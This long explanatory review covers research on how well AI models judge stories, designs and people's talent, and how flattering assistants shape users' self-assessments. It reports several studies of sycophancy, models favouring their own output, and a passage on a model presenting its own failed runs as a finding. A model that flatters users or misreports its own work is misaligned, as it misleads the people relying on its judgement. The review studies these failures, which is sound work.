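The table gives average ratings for the two strongest models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how far the raters agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

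| What the raters judged | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Agreement among raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the suggestion specific to this story? | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Would it improve the story? | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Would it fix the biggest problem? | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Would it repair the deliberate damage? | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| If the model called the story perfect, is it? | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

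The models' suggestions were specific and mostly sound, but they often missed the most important problems. They did best on translated stories, where their suggestions scored 0.58 for repairing the damage, compared with 0.37 for deleted sentences and 0.38 for swapped ones. A missing event is harder to spot than a clumsy phrase because it has to be inferred from the confusion it causes. An assistant may therefore give a novelist good advice about her wording without noticing that she has left out a scene her plot depends on.

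The models were also unreliable when they called a story perfect. Only a quarter of the stories were undamaged, so a model that wrote "perfect" at random would be right 25 percent of the time. The two Bloomz models, the weakest in the test, did no better than that. GPT-4 was right 40 percent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 52 percent, so about half the stories Gemini called perfect were damaged. This measure is somewhat harsh, since deleting a sentence doesn't always spoil a story. When models called damaged stories perfect, the raters' agreement averaged between 0.30 and 0.42, depending on the type of damage, but it was only 0.58 for undamaged stories.

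Only some models were too generous. GPT-3.5 used the phrase in 43 percent of its feedback, but the Gemini models used it less than 10 percent of the time and nearly always found something to change. The raters found the models' suggestions for undamaged stories less useful than those for damaged ones. People were more willing than the models to say that a story had no problems. An assistant that always has another suggestion can keep a writer revising a chapter that is already finished.

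On the last question, whether a story needed more work, raters who had read the same few sentences barely agreed (alpha = 0.15). This low agreement matters as much as any of the models' scores. The novelist who asks whether her chapter is good enough to send is asking the same kind of question about a much longer text. Raters agreed more on whether a particular suggestion would help, which supports Elbow's view that readers agree more on separate points than on an overall grade.

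The eight models date from 2022 to 2024, and the stories average about 62 words. A current assistant would probably catch many more of the faults. But Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, still describe missing the most critical problem as a weakness of language models' feedback. They trained small models to give feedback that addresses the biggest problem, fits the story and offers changes to improve it. These models beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much more widely used system, in automatic and human evaluations.

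Stahl and colleagues built scoring models that predict how people would rate a piece of feedback. The predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with human ratings of how specific the feedback was, but only 0.54 with ratings of whether it addressed the biggest problem. The second correlation must be lower partly because the raters often disagreed about what the biggest problem was.

Studies that ask models to choose the better of two texts have produced different results. *LitBench* (Fein and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of Reddit stories in which one had clearly more votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model tested, picked the more popular story 73 percent of the time. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) pooled five collections of judgements about writing quality, on which leading models barely beat random guessing. A model the researchers trained for the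 task reached 74 percent, so the texts evidently contain evidence of quality that the general-purpose models were not using. The different results also suggest that an assistant may be a better guide to what Reddit readers like than to what professional writers admire.

### Pictures

The clearest comparison for visual work is in graphic design. A dataset also called TASTE, but unrelated to research proposals, contains the judgements of two independent groups of five professional designers. They rated images from four AI image generators on nine criteria, such as typography, layout and colour harmony. According to Full Bleed's *A designer-annotated benchmark for judging AI graphic design*, the AI judges most teams rely on do not match how designers see the work.

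These were machine-made images, so the result applies only loosely to someone who uploads her own watercolour. Design also has conventions that a painter may ignore. Two designers can both point to an illegible line of type, but no such test exists for a landscape. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture* (Vessel et al., 2018) found that people's preferences overlap much less for artworks than for faces or natural scenes. An assistant that calls a painting beautiful may be giving an opinion that half of a reference panel would share.

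### The lean towards praise

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that assistants' feedback depended on what the user hoped to hear. They asked five assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems, sometimes adding that the user really liked or disliked the text, or had or had not written it. GPT-4 then judged whether the feedback was more positive than feedback on the same text without the remark. Feedback became more positive when users said they liked the text and less positive when they said they disliked it. The text hadn't changed, so at least some of those replies must have misjudged it.

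The fault became public knowledge after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. By OpenAI's account, its automated tests had looked good and users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said, correctly, that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The approval of trial users was a poor safeguard, since users of Claude also gave higher ratings than average to conversations that had left them with false beliefs.

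Developers have since reduced the problem. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent on a test designed to provoke them. But the same model tried to prove false theorems 29 percent of the time in *BrokenMath*. The two tests measure different things. A model can stop overpraising a user's poem and still accept a false premise, which is harder to notice because the reply contains no compliments.

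Poor judgement accounts for some of the excess praise. In the experiment by Rashkin and colleagues, the prompts contained no hint of who had written the stories or how the author felt about them, and models still called damaged stories perfect. An assistant that never flattered would therefore still be poor at noticing missing scenes.

### Does asking for brutal honesty help?

People who suspect flattery often tell the assistant to be brutal. This will probably make the reply more negative, since a user's dislike of a text was enough to do so in the 2023 experiment. But a harsher judgement is more accurate only if the added criticism is justified.

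Suppose a reference panel rates four chapters 4, 5, 7 and 8 out of 10. An assistant gives the same chapters 8, 7, 8 and 9. It is 2 points too generous on average, and it also places the worst chapter level with the second best. A common measure of error separates these two faults:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

The assistant's errors are 4, 2, 1 and 1, so the mean squared error is 5.5. Of this, 4 comes from scoring the chapters too high on average and 1.5 from misjudging them relative to each other. If the word "brutal" lowers every score by 2 points, the mean squared error drops to 1.5. If it lowers every score by 4, the mean squared error returns to 5.5, and the assistant is as much too harsh on average as it was too generous before. In all three cases the worst chapter still ties with the second best, so lowering the scores doesn't help the writer decide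 which chapter to fix.

One prompt in Rashkin and colleagues' experiment came close to demanding criticism. It told the model that the story had one problem and challenged the model to find it. This prompt did worst of the four, averaging 0.58 for whether the suggestion would improve the story and 0.44 for whether it would fix the biggest problem. A prompt that listed possible kinds of fault and asked for a bulleted list scored 0.75 and 0.72.

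A list has more chances to include the biggest problem, which explains part of the difference. But another prompt that simply asked for feedback, and also allowed only one sentence, scored 0.69 and 0.54. So the challenge seems to have made the feedback worse. It didn't make the models reliably critical either, since they called the story perfect in 20 percent of replies to the challenge and 15 percent to the plain request.

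These were older models, and "find the one problem" is not quite the same as "be brutal". Still, the results suggest that a writer will learn more by asking about particular kinds of fault than by asking for a harsher tone. She could also test her own assistant by giving it her chapter and a published one she admires, without saying which is which. An obscure chapter is better, because the assistant may recognise a famous one. If the assistant condemns both equally when asked to be brutal, she knows that only the tone has changed.

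### Preferring their own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to its staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the standard and that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Assistants often explain why their rewrite of a paragraph is better than the original, and these results are a reason to discount such explanations.

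An earlier round of the same project shows one way a model can overrate its own work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their answers too low, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did not recognise its mistake and presented these failures as a key finding about the other models. Models in that round were generally better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at tasks that called for judgement.

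Using a more capable model may not reduce its bias towards its own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased, and sometimes more so. The bias may arise because models recognise their own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that the better a model could do this, the more it favoured its own text.

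This bias works against a novelist when the assistant compares her paragraph with its own revision. It may work in her favour if the assistant wrote much of the chapter, because the assistant could then be praising prose that isn't hers.

### Different scores for the same work

An assistant can give the same chapter a 7 in the morning and an 8 in the afternoon, because assistants normally choose each word partly at random. Replies can vary even with the randomness switched off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different replies. They differed because servers process requests in groups of varying size, which slightly changes how the machine rounds numbers. A tiny difference in rounding can change one word, which may then change everything after it.

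Asking several times and taking the average removes some of this noise. If single scores typically stray by 0.8 of a point, the average of four will stray by about 0.4. Averaging does not remove errors that all the replies share, such as a general lean towards praise.

The order in which an assistant sees two texts can also affect its judgement. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict on two answers in only 65 percent of cases when the researchers reversed their order. To account for this effect, Stahl and colleagues had each model compare every pair twice, once in each order, and counted a preference only if it was the same both times. A writer choosing between two openings can do the same in a couple of minutes.

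Errors linked to a person's background do not even out over many people the way random errors do. When GPT-4o scored the 13,000 school essays, it marked those by Asian American students about 1.1 points below the human raters' scores, compared with about 0.9 points below overall. Nobody had told the model the students' ethnicity, and the researchers could not say what in the essays had caused the difference.

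Dialect can influence judgements about people as well as texts. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models statements in African American English and standard American English and asked about the speakers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard American English. A novelist who uses African American English in her work might reasonably wonder whether the dialect is why an assistant doubts her "polish".

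Names can have a similar effect. Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked models for advice about named people in situations such as a hiring decision or a chess match. Names common among Black women got the least favourable results. Giving the model a relevant number could counteract the bias, presumably because it left less to guess. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, found that users' names had little effect on the quality of replies in ordinary ChatGPT use. The bias seems to be stronger when a model has to estimate a stranger's abilities from only a name.

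### Judging a person from one piece of work

Some people ask an assistant to guess their IQ from their chat history, or whether they have the aptitude for law or mathematics. The first guess could be checked against an IQ test, but a chat lacks most of what makes such a test work. Everyone who takes the test faces the same questions under the same conditions, while chat users choose their own subjects, may look things up and may paste in text that someone else wrote.

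*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) compared people's answers to a personality questionnaire with the guesses of a GPT-4-based chatbot that had talked to them. The average correlation was 0.44 when the chatbot steered the conversation towards revealing subjects and 0.22 when the conversation was more natural. Correlations of this size leave a lot of room for error, though ability may be easier or harder to infer than personality.

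The same arithmetic applies to the novelist who asks whether she has talent. Suppose the quality of a single chapter correlates 0.5 with the writer's ability, and that both follow a bell curve. Her chapter is 2 standard deviations above the average for people like her, better than about 98 percent of such chapters. The best estimate of her ability is then

estimate = correlation × score = 0.5 × 2 = 1

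It is only half as far above average as the chapter, because an outstanding chapter usually owes something to luck, an unusually good subject or a helpful editor. The uncertainty around the estimate is

standard deviation = √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87

and the 95 percent range extends 1.96 times that far on each side, from about −0.7 to 2.7. On the scale that IQ tests use, where the average is 100 and a standard deviation is 15 points, a "130" performance would support an estimate of 115 with a range from about 90 to 140. There is about a one in eight chance that the novelist's ability is as exceptional as her chapter. There is the same chance that she is below average.

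Those figures assume that the assistant rates the chapter perfectly. If its ratings correlate only 0.6 with the chapter's true quality, and its errors are unrelated to her ability, the correlation between rating and ability falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The same high rating then gives an estimated ability of 0.6, with a range from about −1.3 to 2.5. An assistant that told her "You have a rare gift" would be ignoring most of that range.

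A weak chapter is equally poor evidence that someone lacks talent. If her chapter were 2 standard deviations below average, and the assistant had rated it without error, the best estimate of her ability would be 1 standard deviation below average, and there would still be a one in eight chance that she was better than average.

The range narrows when the assistant sees more of her work. If it sees four chapters that each correlate 0.5 with ability, and again rates them perfectly, the range extends about 1.3 standard deviations on each side of the estimate instead of 1.7. With ten chapters, it extends about 0.9. These figures assume that her ability is the only shared influence on the chapters' quality. If the same editor had polished all ten, they would all reflect the editor's skill as well as hers, and averaging them would not separate the two.

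## What does an assistant's assessment do to a person's view of their own ability?

A flattering chatbot can raise people's opinion of their own intelligence, while people who write with an assistant tend to lose some confidence in their ability to write without it. Researchers know less about how an assistant's answer affects someone who shows it a chapter and asks whether she has talent. In most of the AI experiments, people discussed politics, quarrels or number puzzles, and much of the best evidence on feedback about a person's own performance predates chatbots.

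### How well people judge themselves without help

People are poor judges of their own ability. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of studies comparing people's self-ratings with their performance. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Self-ratings were more accurate for specific skills than for broad ones, and for tasks that were simple, familiar and objectively scored. Talent for fiction is broad, and a novel is neither simple nor objectively scored, so a first-time novelist's view of her talent is probably less accurate than the average suggests.

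The errors also lean in a flattering direction. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites a well-known study by Kruger and Dunning (1999), in which students who scored in the bottom quarter thought, on average, that they had beaten 62 percent of the group. They had beaten about 12 percent. Many people take this to mean that the least able are especially blind to their own failings, but a low correlation would produce much the same pattern. Suppose people place themselves at the 65th percentile on average, their self-ratings vary as much as their results do, and the correlation between the two is 0.29. Someone at the 12th percentile is 38 points below the middle, so the expected self-rating is

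65 − 0.29 × 38 ≈ 54

That accounts for most of the gap without any special blindness.

When people judge their own ability this poorly, even a mediocre outside opinion can be useful. In the novelist example, the assistant's rating of one chapter had a correlation of 0.3 with her ability, which is about as accurate as the average person's opinion of their own ability. If her errors and the assistant's are unrelated, the best combination of their two estimates has a correlation of about 0.40 with her ability.

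A writer loses the benefit of an assistant's assessment if the assistant takes its opinion from her. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used GPT-5.4-mini to repeat a 2023 test by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, in which users sometimes said that they really liked the text. When the replies with and without that remark differed in warmth, the reply that followed the remark was the warmer one 95 percent of the time. A novelist who says she is pleased with her chapter may therefore hear her own opinion repeated and mistake it for a second opinion.

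### What feedback and praise do

*The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who didn't. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but made it worse in more than a third of the comparisons. Kluger and DeNisi argue that feedback works when it directs attention to the task and fails when it directs attention to the self. For example, a novelist who learns that her first conflict comes on page nine can move it, but learning that she is or isn't gifted makes her think about herself without showing her what to fix.

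*The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007) reproduces a breakdown by type of feedback that mostly fits this account. Feedback that included praise improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 for feedback without praise. Feedback that seriously threatened self-esteem improved it by only 0.08, and discouraging feedback made it worse (−0.14). Feedback from a computer improved performance by 0.41, compared with 0.23 for other feedback, but computers of that era mostly reported scores and correct answers and did not assess people's talent.

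Praise may also do harm later, when something goes wrong. In *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*, Mueller and Dweck (1998) gave American children of about eleven a set of puzzles and told them all that they had done very well. They added that some must be smart and that others must have worked hard. The children then tried a much harder set, were all told that they had done badly, and finished with a third set as easy as the first. Children praised for intelligence solved about one puzzle fewer on the third set than on the first, while those praised for effort solved about one more. Mueller and Dweck argue that children who take success as proof of intelligence will also take failure as proof that they lack it.

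If the same is true of adults, telling a novelist "You have a rare gift" could make their first rejection harder to bear. But the finding is uncertain. Li and Bates (2017) tested 624 Chinese schoolchildren for *Does Mindset Affect Children's Ability, School Achievement, or Response to Challenge?* and found that praise for intelligence did not harm the children's performance.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

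People can go on believing an assessment after they learn that it was worthless. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard showed students 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked which note in each pair was real. They told some students that they had got 24 right and others 10, regardless of their answers. Then they admitted that they had made up the scores in advance. The students given the high score still rated their own performance higher than those given the low score rated theirs, and expected to do better at similar tasks in future.

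The likely reason is that the students had already explained their scores to themselves. Someone who decides that she did well because she is good at reading people's feelings still has that explanation after she learns the score was false. In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues admitted the deception and also described this process to some of the students, whose false beliefs then largely disappeared.

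In the spring of 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT for flattery. A user it had called a brilliant writer could have read within days that it had been flattering everyone, but the experiment suggests that this news would not fully undo the praise. A chatbot also tends to explain its verdict, whereas the students had to think of their own explanations. When ChatGPT praised Allan Brooks's mathematics, it gave him a list of great thinkers who, like him, had no degree.

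Praise may raise people's view of their own performance even when they know beforehand that the praise is empty. In *Silicon Sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that commented on their contributions. Those who knew that the computer's praise had nothing to do with their contributions still rated their own performance more highly than people who got neutral comments, and responded much like people who thought the praise was sincere. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) attribute such results to people's wish to think well of themselves, which makes them readily accept praise that suits the view they already hold.

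The experiment by Fogg and Nass is small and old, and its computer could not hold a conversation. It is still one of the closest matches to the novelist's situation, because the computer commented on what people had done and the researchers then asked them how well they thought they had done.

### Flattering chatbots and self-ratings

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI flattery and self-image. Across three experiments, 3,285 people had short conversations about politics with chatbots. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, another with one that questioned them, and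 a third with one that had no special instructions. A fourth group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and three other political subjects, and the third added Claude and Gemini.

People who had talked to the flattering chatbots were more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits, including intelligence and empathy. The chatbots had almost no basis for judging either trait, since the conversations consisted of only a few messages about politics. An assistant that praises people's actual work can presumably also raise their opinion of their own intelligence, but this is an inference, because no participant submitted any work.

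Participants also saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This makes flattery hard to guard against, because people are likely to be most suspicious of an assistant when it disagrees with them.

The third experiment tested two parts of flattery separately. Some chatbots gave facts that supported the participant's side of the issue, and others offered validation without facts. The one-sided facts did most to make people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the validation did most to make the conversation enjoyable. So a novelist who ignores an assistant's compliments may still be misled if it quotes only her best sentences.

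### Feeling more in the right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined people's judgements of their own conduct. In the most realistic of its three experiments, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers told the model to treat the behaviour of one half of the participants as reasonable and justified, and that of the other half as unreasonable and unjustified. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated themselves about one point more in the right than the second group did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

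The experiment had no neutral version of the chatbot, so the gap between the groups could come from flattery that raised people's confidence, criticism that lowered it, or both. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. If the same is true of creative work, an assistant that summarises a chapter without judging it may leave the writer thinking the assistant liked it.

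Two other experiments, in which 1,605 people read replies to imaginary quarrels, tested whether the effect depended on the reply's tone or apparent source. A warm, chatty reply changed people's view of who was right no more than a machine-like one did. People trusted the adviser less when they thought it was an AI, but its reply swayed them just as much. Similarly, the trainee teachers who thought little of AI feedback still used it. The effect was stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective.

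The paper also contains a much-quoted figure, that AI models approved of users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list the underlying rates in an earlier version. On requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done in 39 percent of cases, while the 11 models averaged 87 percent, more than twice as often. Both rates leave out replies that didn't clearly take a side, which made up more than half of the replies from every model and from the human advisers.

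All of this concerns conduct rather than ability, so it applies to the novelist's case only by analogy. But in both kinds of judgement, people care about the answer, the answer is hard to check, and the assistant has heard only one side.

### More certainty without more knowledge

An assistant can also mislead people without a false statement or a compliment, by choosing evidence that fits what they already think. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out what this would do to a perfectly logical person. Such a person revises a belief by Bayes' rule:

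P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

Here P(h) is how likely the person thought hypothesis h was before seeing the evidence d, P(d | h) is how likely that evidence would be if h were true, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The rule moves the person towards the truth if the evidence is a fair sample of the world. If a chatbot chooses evidence because it fits h, the person is treating a consequence of their own guess as support for that guess.

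Suppose someone has to discover the rule behind sets of three numbers and thinks two rules are equally likely, "any even numbers" and "even numbers that go up by two". 100 sets fit the first rule, and 10 of those also fit the second. The person mentions the second rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 because it fits. That set is ten times as likely under the second rule (1 in 10) as under the first (1 in 100), so the person's confidence in the second rule rises from 50 to 91 percent. Another such example raises it to 99 percent. If the true rule is "any even numbers", the person has become almost certain of something false without making a mistake in logic. Batista and Griffiths prove that a population of such people gets no closer to the truth on average, while each person grows surer of their initial guess.

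They then ran a version of this game with 557 people. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, and everyone started with 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence between rounds.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
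| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To agree with the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no special instructions had about the same effect as the one built to agree. People who used it were the least likely to find the rule but ended up more confident than they began. Those who got random sequences lost most of their confidence, which was justified for most of them because 70 percent still hadn't found the rule. More people in that group dropped out before the final confidence rating (16 percent, compared with 2 percent in the group that always got agreement), so its figures are somewhat less reliable.

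A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to make people feel intelligent and correct, but not instructed on which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8 percent found the rule, so people with an openly flattering chatbot did no worse than people with the ordinary one. That fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that selective facts change people's minds more than validation does.

A number puzzle doesn't directly measure how people judge their own ability, but the same thing could easily happen with a manuscript. If a novelist says dialogue is her strength, the assistant can quote three good exchanges from her chapter. The praise may be fair, but she doesn't know whether the assistant passed over ten bad exchanges, and she is now more confident in her talent for dialogue than three hand-picked examples can justify.

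### Overestimating work done with AI

People can misjudge how well they did with an assistant's help even when it doesn't assess them. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They got about 13 right, roughly three more than a comparison group that had worked without AI, but thought they had got about 17. People who knew more about AI were more confident and less accurate in judging their own results.

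Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* notes that the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most. Fernandes and colleagues found that when people used AI, strong and weak performers overestimated themselves alike. This may mean that people were mainly judging the AI's answers. Someone who wrongly believes that ChatGPT solved 17 problems correctly trusts ChatGPT too much, but doesn't necessarily overrate their own logic.

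People can also mistake what they do with help for what they can do alone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study in which students practised with unrestricted access to a language model, did worse in a later exam without it, and didn't notice the decline. A novelist who revises every page with an assistant could make the same mistake if she judges her ability by her published chapters, and she might not find out how well she writes alone until she has to.

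### Do people allow for the flattery?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the best evidence against the pessimistic view, an experiment with 1,500 people. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to divide money between investments or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided at once, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

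The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for people's leanings than against them. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. On questions with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. They also became more confident that they had decided well, and on those questions some of the added confidence was justified. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the outcome, and 82 percent expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

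The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less than the ordinary one did, but it didn't push them further apart than having no chat. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a certain amount of agreement from a chatbot and discount it, so only unusual flattery misleads them. This fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leanings.

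The experiments disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, which shows that the kind of reply matters but not whether people would be better off without the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with none. They also point out that in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, standard chatbots did not change political attitudes, and only chatbots with special instructions did. A mildly sycophantic assistant could therefore leave people better informed on balance, while a very sycophantic one misleads them.

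This probably doesn't carry over to judgements of talent. An assistant knows a good deal about investments, and its useful information can outweigh its bias, but it knows very little about a novelist's talent, so she can learn less from its assessment. Discounting also corrects only the part of the flattery that is the same for everyone. If a weak chapter and a good one got the same score, she can't tell them apart by discounting the praise or by asking for brutal honesty.

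People also have more at stake in their own talent than in a stock forecast. In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) gave people accurate but incomplete information about how they ranked in intelligence or attractiveness. People revised their beliefs more or less correctly after good news, but after bad news they were erratic, gave it too little weight and became reluctant to learn more. This difference disappeared when the subject was neutral. A novelist might sensibly discount an assistant's flattery about her savings plan but still believe its flattery about her prose.

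### When confidence falls

An assistant can also leave people less confident in their own ability. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to write an argumentative essay in 30 minutes with access to GPT-4.1. Before each new request to the model, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could finish the essay on their own, and how much they trusted the model to help. Confidence fell by an average of 0.115 points per exchange and trust rose by 0.111. Participants averaged about five exchanges, so each change added up to roughly half a point.

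Writers varied widely around this average. Confidence held steady for 57 percent of them. For 27 percent it dropped by two points or more and stayed down, although they had started about as confident as everyone else. Another 11 percent lost at least that much and recovered, and only 4 percent finished clearly more confident than they began.

Writers whose confidence fell asked the model to edit their text more often than those whose confidence held steady. Those who regained confidence asked for comments on their own writing more often than those who didn't. Comments may have helped people regain confidence because they still had to make the changes themselves. It is equally possible that people preferred comments to edits once they felt capable again.

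The experiment had no group that wrote without AI, so some of the loss of confidence may come from the difficulty of writing a timed essay. Participants also first rated their confidence in academic writing in general and later in this particular essay, which may be why some ratings dropped. A fall in confidence isn't always a mistake, since a person who had overrated their writing may have become more realistic. Only 7 percent of participants' requests were for an assessment, so most of the lost confidence must have a cause other than criticism, perhaps just watching a machine produce a competent paragraph in seconds.

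Criticism itself seems to have modest effects, at least in short conversations. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini several sets of instructions, one of which told it to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. In a study of 200 people discussing public policy, people's confidence in their opinions fell in 14 percent of discussions with this franker version and 4 percent of those with the ordinary one. The difference was of borderline significance after correcting for the number of tests. On average, confidence rose whichever version people talked to. Participants found the franker version less respectful and less satisfying.

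Naveed and Fain also had 198 other people write two emails, get feedback on their drafts and revise them. This is one of the few AI experiments in which people received feedback on their own writing. Their emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, with no detectable difference between frank and flattering feedback. Frank feedback led people to add about 15 words, compared with 9 for the ordinary version, but not to write better emails. An email complaining about the wrong pair of headphones leaves little room for improvement, so frankness might matter more for a novel. The results cover the quality of the emails, not how the writers came to see their own ability.

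Wrong discouragement could be harder to correct than wrong praise. A novelist who wrongly believes her chapter is brilliant will probably send it out, and the rejections will give her some reason to think again. She may explain them away, as Brooks did when the experts he wrote to failed to reply, but she will at least have the evidence. A novelist who wrongly believes she has no talent may stop writing. Then no agent will ask to see the rest of the book, and she will have no later, better chapters to compare with the one the assistant disliked.

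## Do hedging and stated uncertainty stop people from over-trusting an assessment?

Hedged wording makes people trust an answer less. It helps them judge the answer only if the hedges appear where the answer is doubtful, and it helps them act only if they have another source of information. Most of the experiments used trivia or medical questions, which have right answers, so the results apply only partly to judging a novelist's chapter.

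### Three sources of doubt

Suppose an assistant tells the novelist, "This is promising, although it may not work for everyone." The assistant may not know whether agents will ask to read more, it may expect good readers to disagree about her ornate prose, or it may not know whether she is writing for adults or teenagers. The sentence fits all three doubts, but each one calls for different wording.

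| Source of doubt | Example | What would settle it | More useful wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown fact | Will agents ask for more? | The agents' replies | "I'd put the chance of a request at about 20 percent." |
| Disagreement among qualified readers | Is the prose too ornate? | Perhaps nothing | "Some editors will enjoy these long sentences and others will cut them." |
| Missing information | Who is the book for? | An answer from the writer | "If it's for twelve-year-olds, it starts too slowly. Who is it for?" |

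A probability suits the question about agents but not the one about prose. "There is a 50 percent chance that this is too ornate" implies a right answer that the assistant hasn't found, but ten editors might split evenly however long they studied the page, and the assistant could be quite sure that they would. Feedback on fiction will often involve this kind of doubt, given how little raters agreed on whether a very short story needed more work.

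Missing information is the easiest problem to fix, since the novelist can say in one sentence who the book is for. If the assistant hedges when it could have asked, it leaves her with a doubt she could have removed by answering.

### Scoring a reviewer's forecasts

For doubts about facts, the Brier score measures how good a set of forecasts is. For each event, p is the probability that the reviewer stated, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

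Brier score = mean of (p − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

Suppose ten novelists send their chapters to agents, and four of them get a request for the full manuscript within three months. A cheerful reviewer had told all ten that their chapters were "promising", which they took to mean a 70 percent chance. The squared error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 for each of the four who got a request and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 for each of the six who didn't:

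(4 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.33

That is worse than saying 50 percent every time. A careful reviewer had looked for specific problems, such as a late first conflict, and had given five of the chapters a 60 percent chance and the other five a 20 percent chance. Three of the stronger five and one of the weaker five got a request:

(3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 + 1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.20

Now suppose the cheerful reviewer learns to hedge and tells everyone that their chapter is "possibly promising", which they take to mean 40 percent. The score improves to 0.24. The Brier score splits into parts that show what the hedge did and didn't achieve:

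Brier score = miscalibration + variance of the outcomes − discrimination

Miscalibration is the squared gap between the stated chance of an event and how often it happened. The variance of the outcomes is the same for every reviewer, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate likely successes from unlikely ones. For the careful reviewer, it is the average of (0.6 − 0.4)² and (0.2 − 0.4)², which is 0.04.

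| Reviewer | Miscalibration | Variance | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
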